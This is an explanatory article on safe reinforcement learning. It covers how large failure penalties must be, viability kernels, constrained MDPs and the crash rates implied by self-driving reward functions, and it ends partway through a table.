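# Penalties for unsafe actions in reinforcement learning, and how far learned safety transfers between tasks

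## Rewards, failures and tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many trials it learns to favour the actions that bring more reward in the long run. This procedure does not treat dangerous actions differently from others, so if a delivery robot is rewarded only for speed, it loses nothing in a crash except the reward it would have collected afterwards. A common remedy is to add a penalty, which is a large negative reward given when something goes wrong. Another is to leave danger out of the reward and have the agent separately learn to estimate how likely an action is to end in failure.

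Both remedies belong to safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, deployment or both. Using a penalty raises the question of how large it should be. Because agents increasingly have more than one job, it also raises the question of whether safety learned in one task transfers to another. A robot that learned to avoid a stairwell while carrying parcels may or may not avoid it when sweeping the floor, depending on what exactly it learned.

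### The decision process and its values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). A state together with an action available there is a state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current pair. Sutton and Barto explain in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that this is best understood as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. For a car near a wall, the state must include speed as well as position, because both affect whether the car can stop in time.

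A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's way of behaving: it gives the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s. The return is the quantity the agent tries to make large:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by the discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the rewards never stop; a constant reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. At γ = 0.9, the interaction would then last about ten more steps on average. Many problems also have a real end, such as a lost game or a wrecked machine. Textbooks fit these episodes into the same formula by having the agent enter an absorbing state, which it never leaves and in which every reward is zero.

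Because outcomes may be random, the agent works with expected returns. The value of a state under a policy π is

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π],

the return the agent can expect from s if it behaves according to π. The Q-value attaches the same idea to a pair:

Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π].

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. It satisfies the recursion Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. This recursion lets a penalty influence behaviour long before the failure. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, repeatedly moves its estimate for a state-action pair towards the observed reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. A bad outcome therefore lowers the estimate for the pair just before it, then for the pair before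 that.

The advantage is the difference

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It removes the general richness or poverty of the surroundings. An action can have a high Q-value merely because the agent is in a lucrative place, and still be the worst thing to do there.

### Failure states, doomed states and unsafe pairs

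A failure state is one that the designer has decided the agent must never enter, such as a crash or a fall. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a rule against entering failure states can become impossible to obey. A car two metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed, but neither braking nor steering can now prevent the crash. The car is in a doomed state, one that is not itself a failure but from which failure is unavoidable.

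Viability theory, the mathematics of whether a system can remain within given bounds, makes the boundary exact. The viability kernel is

K = {s : some policy, starting from s, never enters a failure state}.

A state belongs to the kernel K if at least one course of action from it avoids failure forever, even if every other course leads to failure. A doomed state is any state outside K that is not a failure state. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship. States 1, 2 and 3 form the kernel, while state 4 lies outside both the kernel and the failure set, so a ship there is intact but certain to be lost. In state 3, the ship can survive forever but can never return to states 1 or 2. Membership of the kernel therefore guarantees that survival is possible, but does not guarantee freedom of movement or reward.

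Failure and doom are properties of states, but an agent chooses actions, so safety also needs a definition for state-action pairs. A pair is unsafe if it leads to a failure state or a doomed state. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, call the remaining pairs, whose next state lies in the kernel, the "viable set". They show that a policy starting inside the kernel is safe exactly when it picks only pairs from this set. Any other pair takes the agent out of the kernel, and failure follows in finite time whatever it does next. Every pair in the viable set leads to a state where at least one more such pair is available, so the agent can continue safely forever. If the set is known, the agent can therefore avoid failure by checking each action against it.

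The difference between a doomed state and an unsafe pair also shows where a mistake occurred. In a doomed state every action is unsafe, so the choice among them makes no difference to survival. The mistake is the earlier pair that starts inside the kernel and leads out of it, as when the driver kept accelerating a hundred metres back.

These definitions work when each action has one certain outcome. For random outcomes, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) includes a state in the kernel only if some policy can avoid failure from it with probability one ("almost surely"). If every action has even a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fall, no state meets that standard and the kernel is empty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a looser kernel, with a finite horizon and a probabilistic criterion. Under such a criterion, an unsafe pair is one whose probability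 of failure exceeds a stated limit. That probability depends partly on how the agent behaves afterwards.

Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot is a simple example of the random case. With a low battery, it can search for cans, wait, or go and recharge. Recharging carries no risk of a flat battery, but searching sometimes runs the battery flat, and someone then has to rescue the robot. If a flat battery counts as failure, the pair (low battery, search) is unsafe when the chance of a flat battery exceeds the limit the designer has set.

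### A penalty in the reward, or a cost with a limit

One way to make an agent heed any of this is to change its reward. In the version that Massiani and colleagues study in *Safe Value Functions*, the reward r becomes r − p on reaching a failure state and stays as it was everywhere else, where p, the size of the penalty, is a positive number that the designer picks. The agent then maximises

G − p·ρ,

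where ρ, the discounted risk, equals γ raised to the number of steps until failure, or zero if failure never comes. A policy is safe from a given state exactly when ρ is zero. The value function that an agent learns from this sum is a penalised value function, with task reward and penalty already added together. A designer can also attach the penalty directly to unsafe pairs, if they are known.

The alternative is the constrained MDP. Alongside the reward it has a cost function c(s, a), for instance 1 for entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. Writing J(π) for the expected return of a policy and C(π) for its expected discounted cost, the problem is to

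maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Here the designer states how much failure is tolerable and leaves open how much reward it is worth giving up to avoid it. There can be several costs with a limit each. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that dynamic or linear programming solves such problems in principle when the model is known and the states and actions are few. Outside that range, algorithms usually turn the constraint back into a term of the objective:

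max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. If the cost is 1 on failure and 0 elsewhere, λ is the size of the penalty for failure. Here, though, the learning procedure sets λ. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. The multiplier tends to rise while the policy violates the constraint and to fall otherwise. A simple example is SafeDQN, a baseline in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), which trains a neural network to estimate Q-values from r − λc and corrects λ at the end of each episode. Once learning has settled, a high λ indicates that the agent is sacrificing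 a lot of reward to keep the cost down.

The two formulations are not always interchangeable. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard condition for the constrained problem and its Lagrangian form to be equivalent: Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. No policy can meet this condition when the limit is zero, because costs are never negative. That case, where no failure is acceptable, needs a separate argument, and Massiani and colleagues supply one for deterministic systems in which failure follows within a bounded time of leaving the kernel.

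A limit on expected cost constrains only an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail in some episodes. García and Fernández list this among the drawbacks of constrained criteria, along with the difficulty of choosing the threshold. The practical advantage is that cost and reward can stay separate both in how the designer states the problem and in what the agent learns. A separate learned estimate of future failure is called a safety critic.

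### A new task and a new environment

A task is a reward function in a given environment. The environment consists of the states, actions, transition dynamics and failure states, and several tasks can share it. The parcel robot changes tasks if it starts sweeping in the same building. If someone waxes the floor, the robot takes longer to stop, so its environment has changed even though it is still delivering parcels.

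*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors, linkages and sensors. A heavier arm or a new camera therefore makes a new environment. Under a broader usage, it can also make a new task. Murphy notes that in "multi-task" reinforcement learning a task often means an entire MDP, with its own dynamics as well as its own rewards. He also describes contextual MDPs, in which a hidden parameter alters both, as in a video game that generates a new level for every episode. Results about transfer between tasks in this broad sense may have little bearing on transfer when only the reward changes.

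The narrow sense of "task" is worth keeping because the viability kernel depends on the dynamics and the failure states, not on the reward. The same is true of doomed states and, where outcomes are certain, of unsafe pairs. A new task in the same environment therefore leaves them all unchanged, so in principle the agent has nothing to relearn about danger. A new environment can change all of them. Learned values do depend on the reward, since a Q-value is a sum of rewards and a penalised one mixes those rewards with the penalty. Separating the two does not automatically remove the difficulty. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* considers a design with one function for future reward and one for future cost, and reports that a change in either the reward or the cost requires retraining both completely, even if the dynamics stay constant.

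### The ledge

A small example shows how these quantities interact. An agent on safe ground can stay or leave. Each time it stays, it earns r, and it can stay forever. If it leaves, it walks out along a ledge and cannot return. It earns 1 per step for k steps, then falls and receives −p, and the episode ends.

The fall is the failure state. The positions along the ledge are doomed states: they give reward for a while, but an agent that reaches them can't avoid falling. The viability kernel therefore contains only the safe ground. The unsafe state-action pair that matters is (safe ground, leave), because it is the only one that starts inside the kernel.

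If the agent stays now and at every later step, the value of staying is

Q(stay) = r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

The value of leaving is

Q(leave) = 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ − γᵏp = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) − γᵏp,

that is, k steps of income followed by a penalty that discounting has shrunk by a factor γᵏ. That factor is the discounted risk ρ of leaving.

Let γ = 0.9 and k = 3 in two tasks. In Task A, r = 0, so the agent neither gains nor loses by standing still. In Task B, r = −1, as if each step on safe ground used fuel. The length of the ledge and the fall are the same in both tasks, so they share an environment; changing k would change the environment. The reward r appears only in the value of staying, and the penalty p appears only in the value of leaving. Changing the task therefore changes how staying compares with leaving, without changing the danger.

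### Why designers penalise failure

On the ledge, one could simply forbid the agent to leave. Real systems seldom allow this because the actions that lead to failure are hard to list, even though failure itself is easy to recognise. In the classic pole-balancing problem, where a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright, failure means that the pole has tipped past a given angle or the cart has run off the track. Measuring the pole's angle and the cart's position is enough to detect it. Listing every combination of position, speed, angle and push that makes failure inevitable is much harder. Methods for computing such sets exist, but Massiani, Heim and Trimpe observe that they depend on accurate models and heavy computation, so they are often limited to offline analysis or to systems with few dimensions.

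With a penalty, the designer of a pole-balancing task doesn't have to list the bad pushes. The reward is −1 on each failure and 0 at all other times, so the agent gets the highest return by keeping the pole up as long as possible. It learns which earlier pushes were mistakes. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice that designers should use rewards to specify what the agent should achieve and let it learn how.

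The drawback is that the agent generally has to fail before it can learn from failure. García and Fernández stress that random exploration must visit an undesirable state before that state can be labelled undesirable, and a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot continue. Learning the forbidden pairs directly from experience also requires failures, but fewer. In one simulation by Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, an agent steering a toy hovering craft used 196 samples to learn a control policy that was safe on nearly the whole viability kernel, and entered the failure set four times in the process. A designer with some knowledge of the dynamics can penalise states from which failure is unavoidable, before the failure itself occurs. *Viability of Future Actions* notes that penalising these states earlier also reduces the size of the penalty required.

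## How large a penalty must be when failure can always be avoided

The simplest case is one in which every action has a single certain outcome and the agent starts inside the viability kernel, so it can avoid failure forever. The penalty is then large enough if, from every state in the kernel, the best unsafe action is worth less than the best safe one. On the ledge in Task A, staying is worth 0, so the agent stays if the value of leaving is negative:

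(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) − γᵏp < 0, which means p > (γ⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and k = 3, walking out earns 2.71 before the fall, and discounting shrinks the penalty to 0.729p. The threshold is therefore 2.71/0.729, or about 3.7. The agent walks off the ledge if the penalty is 3 but stays on safe ground if it is 4.

For this calculation, a designer has to know the length of the ledge and the reward for each step on it. These details are rarely available for a real robot, so researchers have derived bounds that use worst-case values instead.

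### A bound from the range of rewards

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) assume only that every reward lies between r_min and r_max and that failure follows an unsafe action within H steps. In their set-up, an agent that enters a failure state stays there and receives −C at every step.

At best, an unsafe action brings the maximum reward for H steps and then −C forever. Its Q-value is therefore at most

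r_max(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) − C(γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …) = [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe forever. At worst, the agent receives the minimum reward at every step, so the Q-value of a safe action is at least r_min/(1 − γ).

Every safe action beats every unsafe one if the upper limit for unsafe actions is below the lower limit for safe ones. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min, and solving for C gives the bound:

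C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.11. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, it must exceed about 193. Because the agent receives a penalty of C at every step after failure, these figures are equivalent to one-time penalties of C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6 and 1,930.

On the ledge in Task A, rewards run from 0 to 1 and H = 3, so C must exceed 1/0.729 − 1, or about 0.37 per step. This is equivalent to a single penalty of 3.7, the same as the threshold calculated directly. They match because the ledge is the worst case in the proof, where the agent earns the maximum reward at every step until it falls and the minimum on safe ground.

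H is easy to miscount. Thomas and colleagues' formal assumption counts steps from the doomed state, but H in their inequality must be counted from the unsafe action, one step earlier. The first position on the ledge is two steps from the fall, but putting H = 2 into the formula gives a single penalty of only 2.3, and the agent would walk off.

The bound also explains why some agents avoid failure without any penalty. Adding a constant bonus of 1 to every reward before failure lowers the required C by 1. In the example with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this makes the required C negative, because losing the bonus is enough to deter failure. Standard simulated walking tasks include such an "alive bonus", and Thomas and colleagues removed it from their experiments so that the task reward would not implicitly encode safety.

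Comparing Q-values requires some knowledge of the dynamics, which the agent usually has to learn. Thomas and colleagues consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states for each state-action pair, and they assume that the set always contains the true one. The agent computes pessimistic Q-values by supposing that the worst state in each set will occur, so these values never exceed the true ones. With C above the bound, the true value of any unsafe action is below r_min/(1 − γ), so its pessimistic value is too. If at least one action has a pessimistic value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe. Far from the agent's past experience, the predicted sets may be so large that no action reaches this threshold.

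Their practical algorithm keeps the penalty formula but averages over several learned models instead of assuming the worst, because that assumption made the agent too conservative and harmed exploration. They tested it on four simulated robots with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, recalculating C from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. The robots' returns were similar to or better than those of robots trained with several safe methods that do not learn a model, and they had a fraction of the safety violations. This is good evidence that the formula gives a useful penalty, but the guarantee does not cover these experiments because the algorithm averages over models.

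### The threshold theorem

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for a single penalty p on reaching a failure state. They assume that failure occurs within some finite time T from every state outside the kernel, where T is the same for all such states. Then there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every p > p*, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe from every state in the kernel. These policies also achieve the highest return of any safe policy, so they solve the constrained problem in which no failure is acceptable.

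Larger penalties keep this property because a safe policy never receives the penalty, so raising p lowers only the returns of unsafe policies. Once all of those rank below the best safe policy, raising p further doesn't change which policy is best.

To find a sufficient penalty, Massiani and colleagues compare the best possible result of an unsafe pair with the worst possible result of a pair in the viable set:

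R_unsafe + γ·V_out < R_viable + γ·V_min.

Here R_unsafe is the largest immediate reward for any unsafe pair, and V_out is the highest penalised value of any state outside the kernel. R_viable is the smallest immediate reward for any pair in the viable set, and V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel when the agent acts as well as it can while remaining safe. If R_out is the largest task reward available outside the kernel, then V_out is at most

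R_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀp.

Substituting this limit and solving for p gives the threshold in discrete time:

p* = [R_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_unsafe − R_viable)/γ − V_min]/γᵀ.

The terms have the following meanings:

- R_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) is the most that the agent could earn between entering a doomed state and failing.
- (R_unsafe − R_viable)/γ is the largest immediate gain from choosing an unsafe pair over a viable one. The division by γ is there because this gain comes one step before the others.
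- V_min is what the agent can be sure of earning if it stays safe. A higher V_min reduces the penalty required, and a negative one increases it.
- The division by γᵀ compensates for discounting, since the agent may receive the penalty as late as T steps after entering the doomed state.

On the ledge with k = 3, the first doomed state is two steps from the fall, so T = 2. In Task A, R_out = R_unsafe = 1 and R_viable = V_min = 0. The bracket is 2.71 + 1.11 = 3.82, and dividing by 0.81 gives about 4.7. A penalty of 4 also works, so meeting the formula's bound is sufficient but not necessary. The true threshold is 3.7, exactly 1 lower, because the formula allows for one more task reward in the failure state itself, where the ledge gives none.

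The gap can be larger in more complicated systems, because the best unsafe pair and the worst safe state may be far apart. The formula requires even the most rewarding unsafe pair to be worse than the least rewarding safe one, but the agent only compares actions available in the same state.

A simulation by Massiani and colleagues shows that the required penalty can vary greatly with the reward, even when the dynamics and failure states stay the same. A toy satellite has to reach a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. If the reward is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. If the satellite instead gets 1 whenever it is near the target height, at whatever speed, it can collect reward on its way to a crash, and the penalty has to be about 111. When high speeds and thruster use reduce the reward, staying safe means losing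 a lot of reward in parts of the kernel, and the penalty has to be about 136.

### When failure is far away

The factor 1/γᵀ makes the required penalty grow exponentially with the time to failure. The ledge again gives exact figures for Task A:

| Steps before the fall (k) | Threshold, γ = 0.9 | Threshold, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| 30 | 226 | 35 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65 |

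With γ = 0.9, the agent's horizon is about ten steps, so a fall after 30 steps is far beyond it, and discounting reduces the penalty to about 4% of its full size. The income on the ledge comes earlier, so it is discounted much less. With γ = 0.99, the same fall is well within the horizon, and a penalty a little larger than the total income of 30 is enough to deter the agent.

Massiani and colleagues show that increasing γ can raise the penalty needed when behaving safely means losing reward. In their example, a robot loses 1 per unit of time on a shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near edge. They work in continuous time, where τ measures the agent's horizon. For a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross and a fall that takes 1, their formula gives a penalty threshold of about 59 at τ = 0.2 and about 4.4 at τ = 1. With still longer horizons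 the threshold rises towards 6, because the reward lost while crossing the shelf counts for more. The formula is exact in this example, since with any smaller penalty there is some state from which falling gives the robot a higher return than staying on the shelf.

A more direct remedy is to penalise the mistake sooner. Suppose the designer can recognise the agent's first step onto the ledge and ends the episode there with a penalty p. The agent's return from that step is then 1 − γp, so with γ = 0.9, any penalty above 1/0.9, or about 1.1, keeps it on safe ground, however long the ledge is.

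If an agent can postpone an inevitable failure for as long as it likes, there may be no finite penalty large enough, because discounting can make any penalty negligible. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on the time to failure. Such a limit always exists in a deterministic system with finitely many states. Once failure is inevitable, the agent can never revisit a state, because it could then repeat the same loop forever and never fail. So it must fail by the time it has visited every state from which failure is inevitable.

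In continuous systems, standard smooth models of motion can violate the assumption. One widely used model of walking robots predicts that from some states a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues argue that this is a flaw of the model near the edge of the kernel, where its accuracy matters little for control. Numerical studies and experience with real robots suggest that a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. Massiani and colleagues also cite a study of honeybees, which slow down so much as they approach a surface that landing would in theory take forever, but which land by sticking their legs out.

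### A penalty based on the number of states

The argument about repeated states also gives a bound that requires no estimate of the time to failure. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses it to design runtime assurance systems, which let an untrusted controller, such as an experimental autopilot, operate a vehicle and switch to a trusted backup when safety requires it. The learning agent decides at each step which controller to use, and it might earn a reward of 1 whenever it uses the untrusted one.

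For a deterministic system with n states and no negative task rewards, Miller and colleagues replace the reward in every unsafe state with a penalty of size

r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)).

Some optimal policy is always a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. Under such a rule, the system either fails in fewer than n steps or enters a loop and never fails. If it fails at step k, its discounted rewards from all other steps, including any after the failure, total less than r_max/(1 − γ), while the discounted penalty is γᵏ/γⁿ times that amount. Since k is smaller than n, the penalty exceeds the rewards and the policy's value is negative. A safe policy never has a negative value, because it receives only task rewards. A safe policy therefore exists exactly when the best achievable value is not negative, and in that case any fixed rule that achieves this value is both safe and optimal among safe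 policies. This test is useful when the designer is not sure that the starting state lies in the kernel.

The drawback is a much larger penalty. The three-step ledge has only four states (safe ground, two positions on the ledge and the fall), but the formula gives a penalty of about 15.2 when 3.7 would be enough. For a system with 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, it gives about 2.3 million, even if every failure is only a few steps away.

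In their experiments with simulated road vehicles and aircraft, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of an episode, which was 150 steps for a cruise-control task and 400 for the others. With γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, the resulting penalties are about 424 and 1,485. The policies they selected stayed safe in all the scenarios tested, including some with starting conditions not used in training. However, safety was also a selection criterion, because they evaluated the network after each of 20 rounds of training and chose the best performer among the safe versions. One task also needed a network twice as wide before training produced a safe policy. The theorem is about optimal policies, and a sufficient penalty does not ensure that training will find one.

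### Why the theorem does not conflict with potential-based shaping

A penalty is a change to the reward, and a well-known result seems to imply that such changes should take a very different form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to speed up learning. Careless shaping can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on that paper, describes an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

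The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to make the extra reward for a move from s to s′ equal to

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent that rides in a circle then gains nothing overall, because it loses on the way out whatever it received on the way in. Shaping of this kind changes every Q-value from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). It subtracts the same amount for every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions and the optimal policies stay the same. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same learning updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial Q-values. A low potential along the ledge would therefore make the agent's initial estimates there pessimistic, and experience would eventually correct them.

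Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, for any extra reward that is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it. A failure penalty is not potential-based. A potential of −p/γ in the failure state and 0 everywhere else does give a reward of −p on entering the failure state, as intended. But if the agent remains there, it also gives a reward of (1 − γ)p/γ at every later step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly p, which cancels the penalty.

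If the episode ends at the failure, the agent never receives the refund. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that terminal states must therefore have a potential of zero, or the leftover potential biases the return. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) breaks this rule to speed up learning, at the risk of changing the optimal policy. A failure penalty amounts to a large negative potential in a terminal state, and its purpose is to change the optimal policy. Without a penalty, the optimal policy in Task A is to walk off the ledge, because 2.71 is more than 0.

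Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original problem, including any that end in failure, whereas a sufficiently large penalty preserves the optimal policies of the constrained problem, in which failure is forbidden. The penalty does not change the return of any safe policy, because safe policies never receive it. On the viable set the extra reward is zero, which is potential-based shaping with Φ = 0 throughout.

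The converse also allows exceptions, because it establishes only that a reward of another form changes the optimal policy in some decision problem, not necessarily this one. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". If the best policy for the original task is already safe, as it is for the satellite with a reward only at its target orbit, it remains optimal when a failure penalty is added.

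### What the designer has to know

To use the bound of Thomas and colleagues, a designer needs the discount factor, the smallest and largest rewards, and H. The designer chooses the discount factor, and also knows the range of rewards in advance if they have capped it. But many rewards depend on quantities such as speed, whose extremes may be unclear. Estimating the range from experience is risky, since the agent may not yet have visited the doomed state with the highest reward.

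The time to failure is harder to determine because it depends on the dynamics of states that a careful designer would rather not explore. A car that cannot avoid an obstacle will hit it within the time it would need to brake to a halt, so the longest stopping time is a safe value for H. For a walking robot or a chemical plant, there may be no such simple limit. Thomas and colleagues tuned H by trying 5 and 10 and keeping the value that worked slightly better.

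The formula of Massiani and colleagues requires even more knowledge. The designer has to know where the kernel ends to separate rewards inside it from rewards outside it. Finding V_min also requires knowing how well the best safe policy does from the worst safe state, which means solving much of the constrained problem that the penalty was supposed to make easier. A designer with a good enough model to do this could forbid the unsafe pairs outright. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are often difficult to obtain, and they offer the formula mainly as a guide to how rewards, discounting and dynamics affect the penalty needed.

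Conservative estimates can replace the unknown quantities in the threshold. The lowest value in the kernel is never less than r_min/(1 − γ), and overestimating the time to failure preserves the guarantee when rewards before failure can be positive. Every penalty above the threshold works in theory, but during learning, large penalties can interfere with exploration and make the learned values less accurate.

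The guarantee also depends on the agent choosing the action with the highest value. Many current algorithms, including the one that Thomas and colleagues build on, add a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the objective, which gives even poor actions some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that with such a bonus, a large enough penalty can make the policy safe to within any chosen tolerance δ, but exact safety is no longer guaranteed. In the exact theory, once the penalty exceeds the threshold, lowering the value of a doomed state has no effect on safe states. But when a neural network represents the values, the same parameters determine both, so a large penalty on doomed states can distort the values of safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty ensures safety in that case.

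## Penalties when some risk of failure remains

The threshold theorem relies on a safe policy never receiving the penalty. On a wet road or in a strong wind, every policy may carry some risk, so even the most careful agent sometimes receives the penalty. The size of the penalty then determines how much extra reward justifies a given increase in risk.

### Risk at a fixed price

Suppose that an action raises the expected task return by g and the probability of failure by q. If the penalty is p and discounting is negligible, the action improves the penalised return when

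g > qp.

With a penalty of 100, a gain of 1 in task reward offsets a 1% risk of failure, and a gain of 10 offsets a 10% risk. If the designer doubles every task reward but leaves the penalty at 100, the gain from the same behaviour offsets twice the risk.

The ledge needs only a small change to become an example. Suppose that at the end of it the agent falls with probability q, and otherwise steps onto firm ground, where the episode ends without a penalty. In Task A, with γ = 0.9 and k = 3, the value of leaving is then

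2.71 − 0.729qp,

and the value of staying is still 0. The agent stays if p is above 3.7/q. That is 3.7 for a certain fall, as before, but about 37 for a 10% chance of falling and about 372 for a 1% chance. With the penalty fixed at 100, the agent leaves whenever the chance of a fall is below 3.7%.

Staying carries no risk in this example, so for any given q some finite penalty is enough to keep the agent safe. Massiani and colleagues expect the threshold theorem to extend to random disturbances in cases like this one, provided the designer replaces the viability kernel with the invariance kernel, its counterpart for systems with disturbances. If that kernel is empty, every policy sometimes incurs the penalty, which then affects the ranking of even the most careful policies. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm optimality in that case, and suggest limits on risk as an alternative.

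### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

An exchange rate can be calculated for any reward function, even if its designer didn't have one in mind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. They had enough information to calculate the rate for nine of the 10.

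Their method compares three trips. In one, the car reaches its destination. In another, it drives well until it crashes halfway there. In the third, it never leaves its parking space. If G is the return of a trip, there is some probability of success, P, at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = P·G(success) + (1 − P)·G(crash).

At that point there are P/(1 − P) successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers the full distance and each crashed trip covers half of it, so the reward function accepts one collision per

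[P/(1 − P) + 0.5] × (length of a successful trip).

For example, suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre, loses 100 in a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. A successful 10 km trip returns 10, and one that crashes after 5 km returns −95. Driving breaks even with parking at 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 100 km. In general, the break-even distance between crashes is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who wants at least a million kilometres between crashes would need a penalty of a million. With a penalty below 5, even a trip certain to crash halfway scores better than staying parked.

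Seven of the nine reward functions ranked the crash above the parked car. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by taking the rate for that age group, the worst among US drivers, and multiplying it by 37 to account for the alcohol.

These estimates are rough. The human rates include only collisions reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world standards should not apply to it. They also left out discounting, which nearly all of the publications used in training, because they consider the undiscounted sum the correct measure for trips that end. None of this is likely to change the conclusion, because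 the gap is as large as a factor of 2,000.

The designers probably did not choose these exchange rates on purpose. Researchers behind eight publications told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. A penalty chosen this way lets the agent learn, but does not necessarily make it drive safely enough for a public road.

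Knox and colleagues argue that the reward function should express the risk that people would accept in the real world. One argument for more lenient penalties is that a beginner heavily penalised for crashing may learn, correctly, that it should not drive at all. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can deal with this problem separately. They could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a low weight on collisions and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Knox and colleagues also propose measuring driving rewards in money, which would make the trade-offs between outcomes explicit. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in autonomous driving research.

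### Why a penalty cannot enforce a risk limit

Massiani and colleagues show with a very small example that even the best possible penalty can fail to produce exactly the amount of risk a designer considers acceptable.

An agent starts in a safe state and has two actions. Staying earns nothing and carries no risk. Leaving earns a reward of 1 and leads to certain failure. The agent may choose at random, leaving with probability θ. With the timing that Massiani and colleagues use, its expected return is γθ, its discounted risk is also γθ, and the penalty arrives one step later. The penalised return is therefore

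γθ − γ²pθ = γθ(1 − γp).

They set γ at 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk at 0.01. The limit requires 0.1θ ≤ 0.01, so the agent may leave with probability θ of at most 0.1. Since the return rises with θ, the best permitted policy is to leave exactly 10% of the time.

No penalty makes the agent prefer this policy to all others. The penalised return is 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p), and its maximum depends on p as follows:

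| Penalty | Best probability of leaving | Discounted risk (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
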